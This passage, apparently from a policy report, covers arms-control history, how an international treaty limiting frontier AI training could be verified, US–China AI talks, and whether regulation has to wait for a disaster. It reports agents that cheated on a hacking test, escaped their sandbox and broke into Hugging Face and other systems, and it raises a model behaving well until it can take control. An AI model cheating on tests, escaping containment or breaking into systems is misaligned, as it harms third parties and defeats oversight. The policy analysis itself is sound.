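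The terms of the treaty had been available since 1981, so Gorbachev best explains why the two countries agreed in 1987. The protests help to explain why Reagan had made a generous-sounding offer that some of his own officials expected Moscow to refuse. Once the American missiles were in place, Gorbachev could get them removed in return. If this is right, the protesters' failure to stop the missiles in 1983 also contributed to the treaty, since the Soviet Union would otherwise have had less reason to give up its own.

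The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of having deployed a banned missile.

### Biological and chemical weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. His reasons were mostly about national self-interest. The weapons were unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also help weaker countries more than strong ones, so Americans would be safer if nobody developed it further.

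Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had spent years making this argument to officials, including his former colleague Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser. He also had links to Pugwash, and the Meselson CBW Archive lists a 1962 letter to him from Rotblat. Public pressure played a smaller part. Americans were angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and about a nerve gas test in Utah that apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. But biological weapons did not draw mass protests like those against fallout.

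Britain had already proposed a treaty, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may keep germs for peaceful and protective purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country might have a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson himself found that explanation plausible until he led an investigation there in the 1990s. Private contacts between scientists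 may help rivals trust each other, but they are a poor substitute for inspectors with a right of entry.

A senior Soviet scientist revealed the program when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The convention gave the Soviets no way to check whether the United States was complying, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

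The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while international inspectors watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, and a member can demand a surprise inspection of another member. By July 2023, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine, but Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria.

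Inspections also suit chemical weapons better than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and the factories and stores are fairly easy to recognize. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample, using the same equipment as a vaccine maker, and then destroy the evidence. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the biological convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of companies and defense laboratories.

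### What rivals would give up, and what they could check

| Agreement | What the strongest states kept | How members could check |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | No atomic weapons, in the end | UN control of dangerous plants |
| Partial Test Ban | Underground tests | Their own instruments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Their nuclear weapons | Inspections of countries without the bomb |
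| Biological Weapons Convention | Their nuclear weapons | No inspections |
| INF Treaty | Their other nuclear weapons | Inspectors at bases and factories |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Their nuclear weapons | Declarations and inspections |

No superpower gave up a weapon it considered essential to its security, so self-interest was always necessary for a limit, though rarely enough. Kennedy and Khrushchev both had reasons to want a test ban well before they trusted each other enough to sign one. Of the agreements in the table, only the Baruch Plan would have taken away the most powerful weapon of its day, and it failed. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive would find it about as hard to give up as that weapon.

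Arms agreements can work without inspectors when violations are visible from abroad. Neither the test ban nor the biological convention provided for inspections, but the three original signatories of the test ban stopped testing in the atmosphere, while the Soviet Union ignored the biological ban. The difference was that any country with the right instruments could detect an atmospheric test from outside, whereas nobody could see into a Soviet laboratory. When violations can't be seen from abroad, inspectors need access to places that the host, especially one that feels weak, would rather hide.

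Dangerous moments had mixed effects too. The Cuban missile crisis made the test ban more likely, but the shooting down of an American spy plane in 1960 had ruined an earlier chance of agreement, and the Berlin crisis had helped end the pause in testing.

Public pressure worked mainly on democratic leaders, and it did more to get them to negotiate than to shape the agreements they signed. It was strongest when people feared dangers close to home, such as fallout in their children's milk or missiles in their own countries. Soviet citizens couldn't vote their leaders out or organize freely against them, so foreign campaigners needed other ways to reach those leaders. Kraft and Sachse cite Matthew Evangelista's finding that Pugwash and an international physicians' group gave outsiders some chance to influence Soviet leaders. That influence depended on who was in power, because Stalin wanted scientists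 to build him a bomb, whereas Gorbachev was willing to listen to those who wanted disarmament.

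## What would make an AI agreement between rival states hold?

The Soviet Union got away with breaking the ban on biological weapons because nobody abroad could see inside its laboratories. A large data center is easier to find than a laboratory, but nobody outside can tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to show the other what its chips were doing without revealing military plans, company secrets or the models themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that two governments might fear AI enough to prefer mutual restraint and still fail to agree because they couldn't check on each other.

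### How much warning is enough?

Each side also has to discover cheating early enough to respond. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and a government secretly keeps some chips like Nvidia's H200, the best that China can buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate, 1,000 hidden chips would take about 290 days to finish a run of that size. A rival that found them after 200 days would have about 90 days to restart its own training, cut off trade or threaten sabotage. But 10,000 hidden chips would finish in about 29 days, perhaps before anyone noticed.

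Inspectors can miss some chips, as long as the hidden ones are too few to finish a forbidden training run in the time it takes to detect the run and respond.

### Counting the chips

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes one possible system. Governments would forbid training above a limit, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, and let rivals check compliance. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

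A few plants make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Inspectors would start counting chips at these plants, where they could record each new one and follow it to its data center. Chips already sold are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones.

Barnett suggests that new chips should stop working unless their location is verified. One way to verify it is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometers of that computer. That would often be precise enough to identify the country the chip is in, but not the building.

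Governments can also use satellites, spies, and records of purchases and electricity use to look for undeclared sites. A site with 100,000 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, but one with 1,000 chips draws about 1.4 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors would check the equipment inside a declared data center against the official list and install cameras and seals to reveal later tampering. Governments can make these visits easier to accept by keeping AI chips away from secret military equipment.

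Inspectors would still not know what the chips were computing. Harack and colleagues propose a way to find out without reading the operator's secrets. If Chinese inspectors were checking an American company, it might work like this:

1. While the chips run, trusted hardware turns the data, code and model into a short string of characters, known as a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing about them, but changing any of them would change the string.
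2. The inspectors receive the strings, and the company keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the work to examine. The company sends the data for it to a neutral data center, which both governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there recalculate the strings. If they match, the company has sent the real data.
5. Software tests whether the work broke the rules. The inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, so that the company can't train a model just to pass them.
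6. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Inspectors who checked 500 random samples of a data center's work would have a 99% chance of finding forbidden training if it made up 1% of that work. But a state may refuse inspections because it thinks the inspectors would be spies, as Khrushchev did in 1963 when he withdrew his offer of two or three a year. A check that showed only whether the state had broken the rules would partly address that objection, though people would still have to visit the site to make sure nobody had tampered with the hardware.

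The chips themselves could supply evidence that a state is complying. Nvidia's recent chips support confidential computing, which lets people run a program on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't count on it if the United States or China tried hard to break in. Designing a more secure chip would take years. A rival state also couldn't rule out hidden circuits, because examining an entire advanced chip destroys it.

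Alternatively, separate devices could record the traffic on the cables between chips. These could use older technology, so the two countries might build them together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might produce the devices within months, but don't know how hard or expensive it would be to install them everywhere.

If governments didn't trust either method enough, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm that they were off. Barnett calls this a last resort, because everyone would lose the useful work those chips do.

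### Asking the staff

A secret project would need some of the few researchers who can advance the most capable models. Barnett suggests interviewing these researchers regularly about their work. Rivals might also notice if several well-known researchers stopped publishing and disappeared from public view.

Whistleblowers could reveal a site that satellites missed. But a Chinese engineer who told an American inspector about a secret training run would risk prosecution for betraying state secrets, and so would an American on a classified project. A treaty would have to make such reports legal. Inspectors could also interview every employee alone, so nobody could tell who had talked. Harack and colleagues think that governments could set up checks on staff fairly quickly, but that these checks are too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves.

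### What already works

| Task | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centers | Satellites, power and purchase records, spying | A reliable way to find small ones |
| Locating chips | Sales and export records | Location checks that owners can't disable |
| Testing a company's model privately | Confidential computing | Protection against attacks by a major power |
| Checking what all large data centers compute | Nothing on this scale | Devices for the cables; a neutral data center |
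| Proving that nobody kept a copy of a model | Nothing | A method that works |

Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have already demonstrated private testing. They inspected the code together, then ran it on data that each kept secret from the others. Harack believes companies and regulators could use this approach widely today.

The parties to that test were cooperating, but rival governments might not. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists research problems that need significant progress from engineers before states can check compliance with confidence. The five-year estimate assumes that governments will pay for the work, and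 most have barely begun.

Even good checks will produce false alarms. If inspectors check 100 data centers a month and wrongly suspect 1% of them, they will accuse an innocent operator about once a month. Requiring two independent methods to agree would reduce that to about once in eight years. But if each method catches 90% of cheaters, requiring both to agree would catch only 81%. An agreement would probably work better if one alarm triggered a closer inspection and retaliation required stronger evidence.

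### Who would join?

Researchers and campaigners have suggested several kinds of institution to run such an agreement.

| Model | Who would want to join | Who would hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | States that fear a rival's secret project | States with secret military AI |
| Non-proliferation bargain | States that can't afford frontier AI but want to use it | States with AI ambitions of their own |
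| Shared laboratory | States that are behind | The leader and its companies |
| Trade club | States that need foreign chips or customers | States that can make their own chips |

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines that agency's methods one by one as a possible guide for AI. The United States and China could instead inspect each other directly, as the United States and Russia did under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Neither would then have to trust an international staff with its secrets, but other countries would have to trust the two powers' findings or send their own inspectors.

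A non-proliferation bargain would give other countries access to AI if they promised not to train frontier models. They could rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, which would keep the chips in a few places where inspectors could count them. A country that could never afford a frontier model would give up little. France and India might refuse, because they want their own AI industries and a supplier could cut them off in a dispute. The bargain would also do nothing to slow the two leading countries unless they accepted limits too.

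In 2023 Andrea Miotti and two co-authors proposed a shared laboratory that would be the only one allowed to build the most advanced AI. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to pool resources, because members can usually see what a joint institution does with them. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under common control after the Second World War. A country that was behind in AI could gain a lot from a shared laboratory. The United States would be giving up its lead, so it would probably join only if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared sharing it. Members could still run secret laboratories, so the agreement would also need inspectors.

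Members of a trade club would sell chips and AI services freely to one another and restrict sales to outsiders, much as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would be essential because their companies supply chipmaking machines, processors and memory. They would want to join if their largest customers were members. China might accept monitoring in return for better chips, but the offer becomes less attractive as China learns to make its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own industry.

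Direct inspections between the US and China seem the most practical start because they require the fewest governments to agree. Barnett also considers an agreement between the two plausible, with each country then bringing in its allies. Trade benefits could help persuade the remaining countries to join.

### Promises to share the gains

A state might stop racing if its rival promised it a share of the benefits. Suppose carefully built superintelligence would be worth 100 to the United States and China together. If they race, there is a 15% chance that both lose everything. Otherwise the winner takes all, and the United States has a 70% chance of winning. Racing is then worth about 60 to the United States and 26 to China, so both would do better with a careful project that split the gains 65 to 35.

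But if the project gave the United States control of superintelligence, it could keep all 100, and China might have no way to make it share. China can foresee this, so it has little reason to accept the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Signing early would help, because neither side yet knows who will win and each can still hurt the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to speed up research dramatically. But signing early doesn't make either side keep its promises later. Tan's proposal for binding promises between states has the same weakness, because it depends on someone being able to enforce them.

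Companies can bind themselves more easily than states can. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a contract under which an AI company would give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A court could enforce it against a company, at least while the company was weaker than the state, but no court could enforce such a contract against a government with superintelligence.

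States could instead share the gains in installments, beginning before anyone has won. If one side stopped sharing, the other could stop cooperating while it still had something to withhold. They could also spread AI production across countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain among democratic countries, to make it harder for anyone to seize too much power. Including China would give it assets the United States couldn't simply take back.

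But China could use those data centers to race. Harack and colleagues point out that a state will send chips or knowledge abroad only if it can tolerate the risk of misuse. Letting China use American models over the internet would be safer for the United States, but it would be a poor guarantee for China because the United States could withdraw access at any time. The more securely China holds its share, the more the agreement depends on inspectors to monitor how China uses it.

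### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to begin a wider dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first session took place shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, according to Roytburg's (2026) *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

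At the September summit, the United States and China announced further talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match closely, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". An agreement to limit superintelligence would need much more careful definitions.

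The planned US-China channel could be useful because AI incidents have already crossed borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports. California gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, and those reports go to the state, so the federal government might have nothing to tell China for two weeks.

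In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

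Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but didn't say what these would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change for Trump, who had resisted Xi's call for safeguards in September. But he also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That week his administration tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

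Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council in September, according to the Associated Press. The Council is unlikely to impose limits, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Some American legislators want to go much further than their president. The Sanders–Casar bill calls for international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari said in November that Congress must ban it and pause advanced AI development without waiting for 2027. Neither proposal has the votes to commit the United States to a treaty, which requires the support of the president and two-thirds of the Senate.

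### Reasons to doubt that limits would hold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both figures to the hidden chips in the earlier example.

| Hidden chips | Time to finish the run today | A year later, if needs fall 3-fold | A year later, if needs fall 60-fold |
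|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 48 days |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 12 hours |

Governments could keep up with the slower rate for a while by lowering the limit and monitoring smaller sites, but at the faster rate they would soon have to monitor almost everyone who owned a few chips. Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, though that restriction would be hard to enforce in a classified laboratory. Interviews with human researchers would reveal much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

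A cheater could also divide one large training run among many small sites. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between the groups. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could divide runs this way with little loss of efficiency, and that training needs might fall rapidly. They still thought verification was possible, but inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

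Finished models are even easier to hide. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A treaty requiring the deletion of a dangerous model would have to rely on a promise that no copies remained.

The political doubts are at least as serious. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each still hopes to win. Both may also refuse to open military data centers to inspectors.

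*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the United States might not need an agreement if export controls and strong security preserved its lead in AI. This strategy would reduce the danger from China only while the lead lasted, and American companies could still lose control of their own models unless the United States also restrained them.

Barnett concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today. The START treaties show that hostile governments can change their minds when they fear the alternative enough. If leaders changed their minds about AI inspections, they would need equipment that doesn't exist yet and could take years to build. The two countries could start developing the cable devices and planning a neutral data center now, since neither step would require them to accept limits on their AI.

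## Does strong action have to wait for a disaster?

Governments have barely begun to pay for the equipment that an AI agreement would need. Many people in AI policy doubt that governments will accept real limits until AI has visibly hurt someone. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that industries will act against their short-term interests in an emergency, but that with AI "we don't have clear and present danger". *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, calls the lack of agreement about the danger the first obstacle to any ban.

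Governments sometimes act before any visible harm. Nixon gave up biological weapons without a biological disaster, and California passed SB 53 about ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Harm isn't always enough to prompt strong action, either. Air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, and people still drive. Still, it's plausible that a disaster can get a strong law passed when powerful opponents had been blocking it.

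### The drug law of 1962

American drug law fits this version well. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and 105 people died. The outcry led Congress to require evidence that a drug was safe before it went on sale, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*.

By the early 1960s Senator Estes Kefauver had spent several years campaigning for tighter rules on the drug industry. His bill to lower drug prices and increase government control over the industry lacked support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*. In July 1962, as the bill lost momentum, Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad had given to pregnant women for morning sickness.

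Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved it, but about 20,000 Americans had taken it in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA found 17 American babies injured by the drug. EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* notes that Congress had earlier seemed ready to block drug reform. But both houses passed Kefauver's bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, about three months after the story broke.

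Congress removed Kefauver's price controls from the bill and added provisions that FDA officials had drafted to prevent another thalidomide, according to the FDA exhibit *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The law also made companies prove that new drugs worked. That requirement had little to do with the scandal, since thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it passed because it was in a bill that the scandal had made Congress want to pass.

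Britain had allowed thalidomide on the market, so it had more reason to act than the United States. British officials were already quietly debating reform, but Parliament didn't pass a Medicines Act until 1968, and it took effect only in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. The comparison suggests that having a bill ready saves years. But the United States also had an experienced drug regulator and a law it could amend, so Kefauver's draft can't be the only reason it acted faster.

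### What the attack on Hugging Face changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026). It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world, and deliberately left some safeguards off. Hundreds of AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. They were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody noticed for days.

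More incidents soon came to light. OpenAI's agents had also compromised a customer of Modal, another company. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its own models. Wiblin wants Congress to ask about another case, in which a swarm of agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI, because the company hasn't told the full story.

Legislators from both parties quickly cited the attack. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" for their models. Jay Obernolte used the attack to argue for more money for the federal center that tests AI models (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). After Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins, Lori Trahan called for hearings and for passage of the FRONTIER Act, the oversight bill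 she was promoting with Obernolte. In September, two more House members proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

| Response | Already under way in June? | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in some training | No | Lasted two weeks |
| Senate investigation and hearing | No | No agreement on next steps |
| Bills on kill switches and agent security | Unclear | Not law |
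| FRONTIER Act | Yes, its sponsors had published a draft | Not law |
| Federal testing of new models | Yes, under an executive order | Still voluntary |

The attack clearly caused OpenAI's pause, but its effect on Congress is harder to isolate. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack but only two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley used recent warnings about AI's existential risk to support his inquiry. Congress was away for part of those seven weeks, so the delay doesn't prove that the resignation mattered more. Wiblin thinks the two events together did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action.

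Sam Altman declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley argued AI companies should pay for the damage their systems do, while other senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a legal group had asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

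Several of these legislators already favored strong action before the attack. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who also spoke at the hearing, had sponsored a bill with binding AI rules in 2025. The attack gave them a better argument and more attention, but apparently not enough new allies. Congress also has a poor record of following through on technology. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and that Congress has done little about it since.

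Polls don't show how much the attack moved the public, because pollsters asked different questions before and after it.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and there is no easy way to fix the system responsible. This helps explain why the attack prompted less action than thalidomide did. AI clearly caused the break-in at Hugging Face, but it injured nobody, and because OpenAI had switched off some of its own safeguards, people could blame the test rather than the technology. Anyone could also understand a photograph of a baby without arms, while most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

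### Could preventing small accidents make a large one more likely?

If accidents alert people to the dangers of AI, preventing one might make a later catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further development in time.

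They think an accident could make a ban more likely by convincing people that the danger is real and by giving rival governments an obvious place to draw the line, such as the ability that caused the accident. They therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to turn accidents and near-accidents into bans. They don't conclude that anyone should let a particular accident happen, because preventing it avoids real harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

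Nobody should act on the most extreme form of this argument, though a rough calculation (not from the paper) shows why it is tempting. Suppose a ban would cut the chance of human extinction by five percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would save 400 million lives on average. Losing a city of 100,000 people would then be "worth it" if it made the ban just 0.025 percentage points more likely. But nobody can estimate the political effect of a disaster that precisely, or even be sure it would make a ban more likely. Two rival governments might blame each other and race harder.

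In a reply published in *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies will describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a huge one may come too late. Worst of all, there may be no warning shot, because a dangerous model might behave well until it is powerful enough to take control.

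They would rather use anger about jobs. If AI put many people out of work quickly, unions in many countries might demand a freeze on more capable AI, which would also reduce the risk of extinction. They even suggest that safety advocates might support faster automation for a while, because when jobs disappear gradually, the workers who lose them tend to blame themselves instead of organizing. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, and that the plan might defeat itself if the public learned of it. The second problem seems serious, because they have published the plan in a journal.

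Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They couldn't think of a good historical example of labor unrest permanently banning automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. The Luddites, who opposed textile machines in nineteenth-century England, failed. American workers also have little influence over China's policy. The more widely businesses use AI, the harder it is to remove, so faster automation might make a ban less likely.

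Their criticism of the automation plan is convincing, but their defense of their own plan is less so. The original paper says that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before a model's release, and it describes liability as less likely to prevent accidents. That preference goes beyond using accidents that would have happened anyway.

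The modest version of accident leveraging avoids the ethical objection, because advocates still try to prevent every accident while preparing for those that happen. They can also publicize near misses. The imaginary case leaves this out by assuming that nobody reacts when the city survives. Congress acted on thalidomide even though the United States had largely escaped it, but the injured children abroad had shown what the FDA prevented. At Hawley's hearing, Chris Painter, who heads the AI testing group METR, asked for more public information about incidents and how well safeguards work (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). This would give people some of the warning without the deaths, although the attack on Hugging Face shows that publicity alone may not produce a law.

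### The chance to act may not last

Waiting for a disaster can work only if governments are still able to stop AI when the disaster comes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks how they could lose that ability and judges how hard each kind of loss would be to reverse.

| What could go wrong | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI chips spread to owners whom nobody can trace | With difficulty |
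| Training becomes so efficient that a few chips are enough | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| The economy and the military come to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain too much political influence | Yes |
| Rival states refuse inspections | Yes |

Restricting AI gets harder every year as more people and institutions come to depend on it. A government that uses AI in its offices and armed forces has more to lose from restrictions, and so do investors who have paid for data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving. People may also grow attached to AI companions, or hope that AI will cure their illnesses. Letting people keep the models they already use, as Barnett proposes, would make it easier to stop further development.

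Companies can use their wealth to lobby against limits, and may use their own models to win over the public. Barnett mentions a documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. He considers company influence a reversible problem, but it could delay action until an irreversible one has happened.

The problems can also make one another worse. A government that expected a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand, which would make the ban harder to enforce. An alarming accident could therefore prompt governments to stockpile chips as well as start talks. A war between the United States and China would make talks nearly impossible and give both countries a stronger reason to build more powerful AI.

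If each year brought a 20% chance of a disaster shocking enough to make governments act, and a 10% chance of passing the point of no return, after which they couldn't act, the disaster would come first only about 64% of the time. These numbers are invented. Barnett offers no real ones because he thinks nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies. The disaster might itself be the point of no return, if it began with a dangerous model copying itself onto computers around the world.

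Barnett's institute wants a halt, and his ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Governments also still have a good deal of power over AI companies, as the Trump administration showed in June when it made Anthropic temporarily suspend its most advanced models. But Barnett's immediate proposals don't depend on his being right about the timing. He wants governments to trace chips, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and require companies to report dangerous abilities and incidents. These steps would cost fairly little even if the danger turned out to be small.

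### Writing the law before the accident

People who disagree about accidents can still agree to prepare for them. Wiblin guesses that it would take another event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face to change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override his veto. That event might be an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use or, at worst, a pandemic caused by AI. Political willingness to act could then be 10 or 100 times greater than today, so he wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think.

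Kefauver had a bill, a subcommittee and years of public argument behind him, and the FDA had experts who could adapt the bill in weeks. AI advocates would need much the same, including sponsors in both parties and allies who already agree on what to ask for. They would also need several drafts, since a law written for a computer break-in could be useless after a pandemic. Companies can prepare too, and Anthropic has already circulated a draft bill. After a disaster, Congress may use whatever text is ready.

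Wiblin expects a severe accident to change the debate in ways that could make laws worse. Many more legislators would take part, and most of them would know little about AI. They would need a simple message for the public, probably "ban superintelligence". People might be angry enough to want to hurt AI companies, whether or not that made anyone safer. Congress could then shut down harmless products while overlooking the training of new models inside the companies.

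The drug laws also had drawbacks. *Orphans in the Market* links the expensive trials required by the 1962 law to the idea of "orphan" drugs, medicines that companies neglect because the drugs wouldn't make enough money. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the laws of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that made drug development depend on animal tests. It points out that those tests would have missed thalidomide's danger, because the drug doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. This is a good argument against relying on particular tests, but a weak one against making companies show that their drugs are safe. The 1962 law also wasn't entirely a panicked reaction, since Kefauver had begun work on it years earlier.

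Britain took longer to pass its law, which still had gaps. The Medicines Act covered only new drugs, so doctors could keep using thousands of older ones without any review. Officials began checking the older drugs in 1975 and finished in 1990.

An AI law written after a break-in could be just as badly aimed. For example, it could require a kill switch, which might stop an agent on its developer's computers but not a copy that had already escaped to someone else's. Legislators could reduce this danger by writing duties that cover more than the last accident, such as a duty to show that a model can't escape, and letting the regulator choose the tests. They could also make the strictest emergency powers expire after a year unless Congress renewed them. By then, investigators should know much more about what went wrong.

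## Which strategies worked in the past, and how far does that carry over to AI?

Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962 only after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies. In 1974 a group of biologists stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was hurt. The American government spent two decades trying to keep encryption from spreading, with less success. This section compares these three cases with ten treaties, laws and campaigns from other decades. Thirteen cases are enough to look for patterns, but any pattern we find could easily be a coincidence.

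### The biologists who paused their own work

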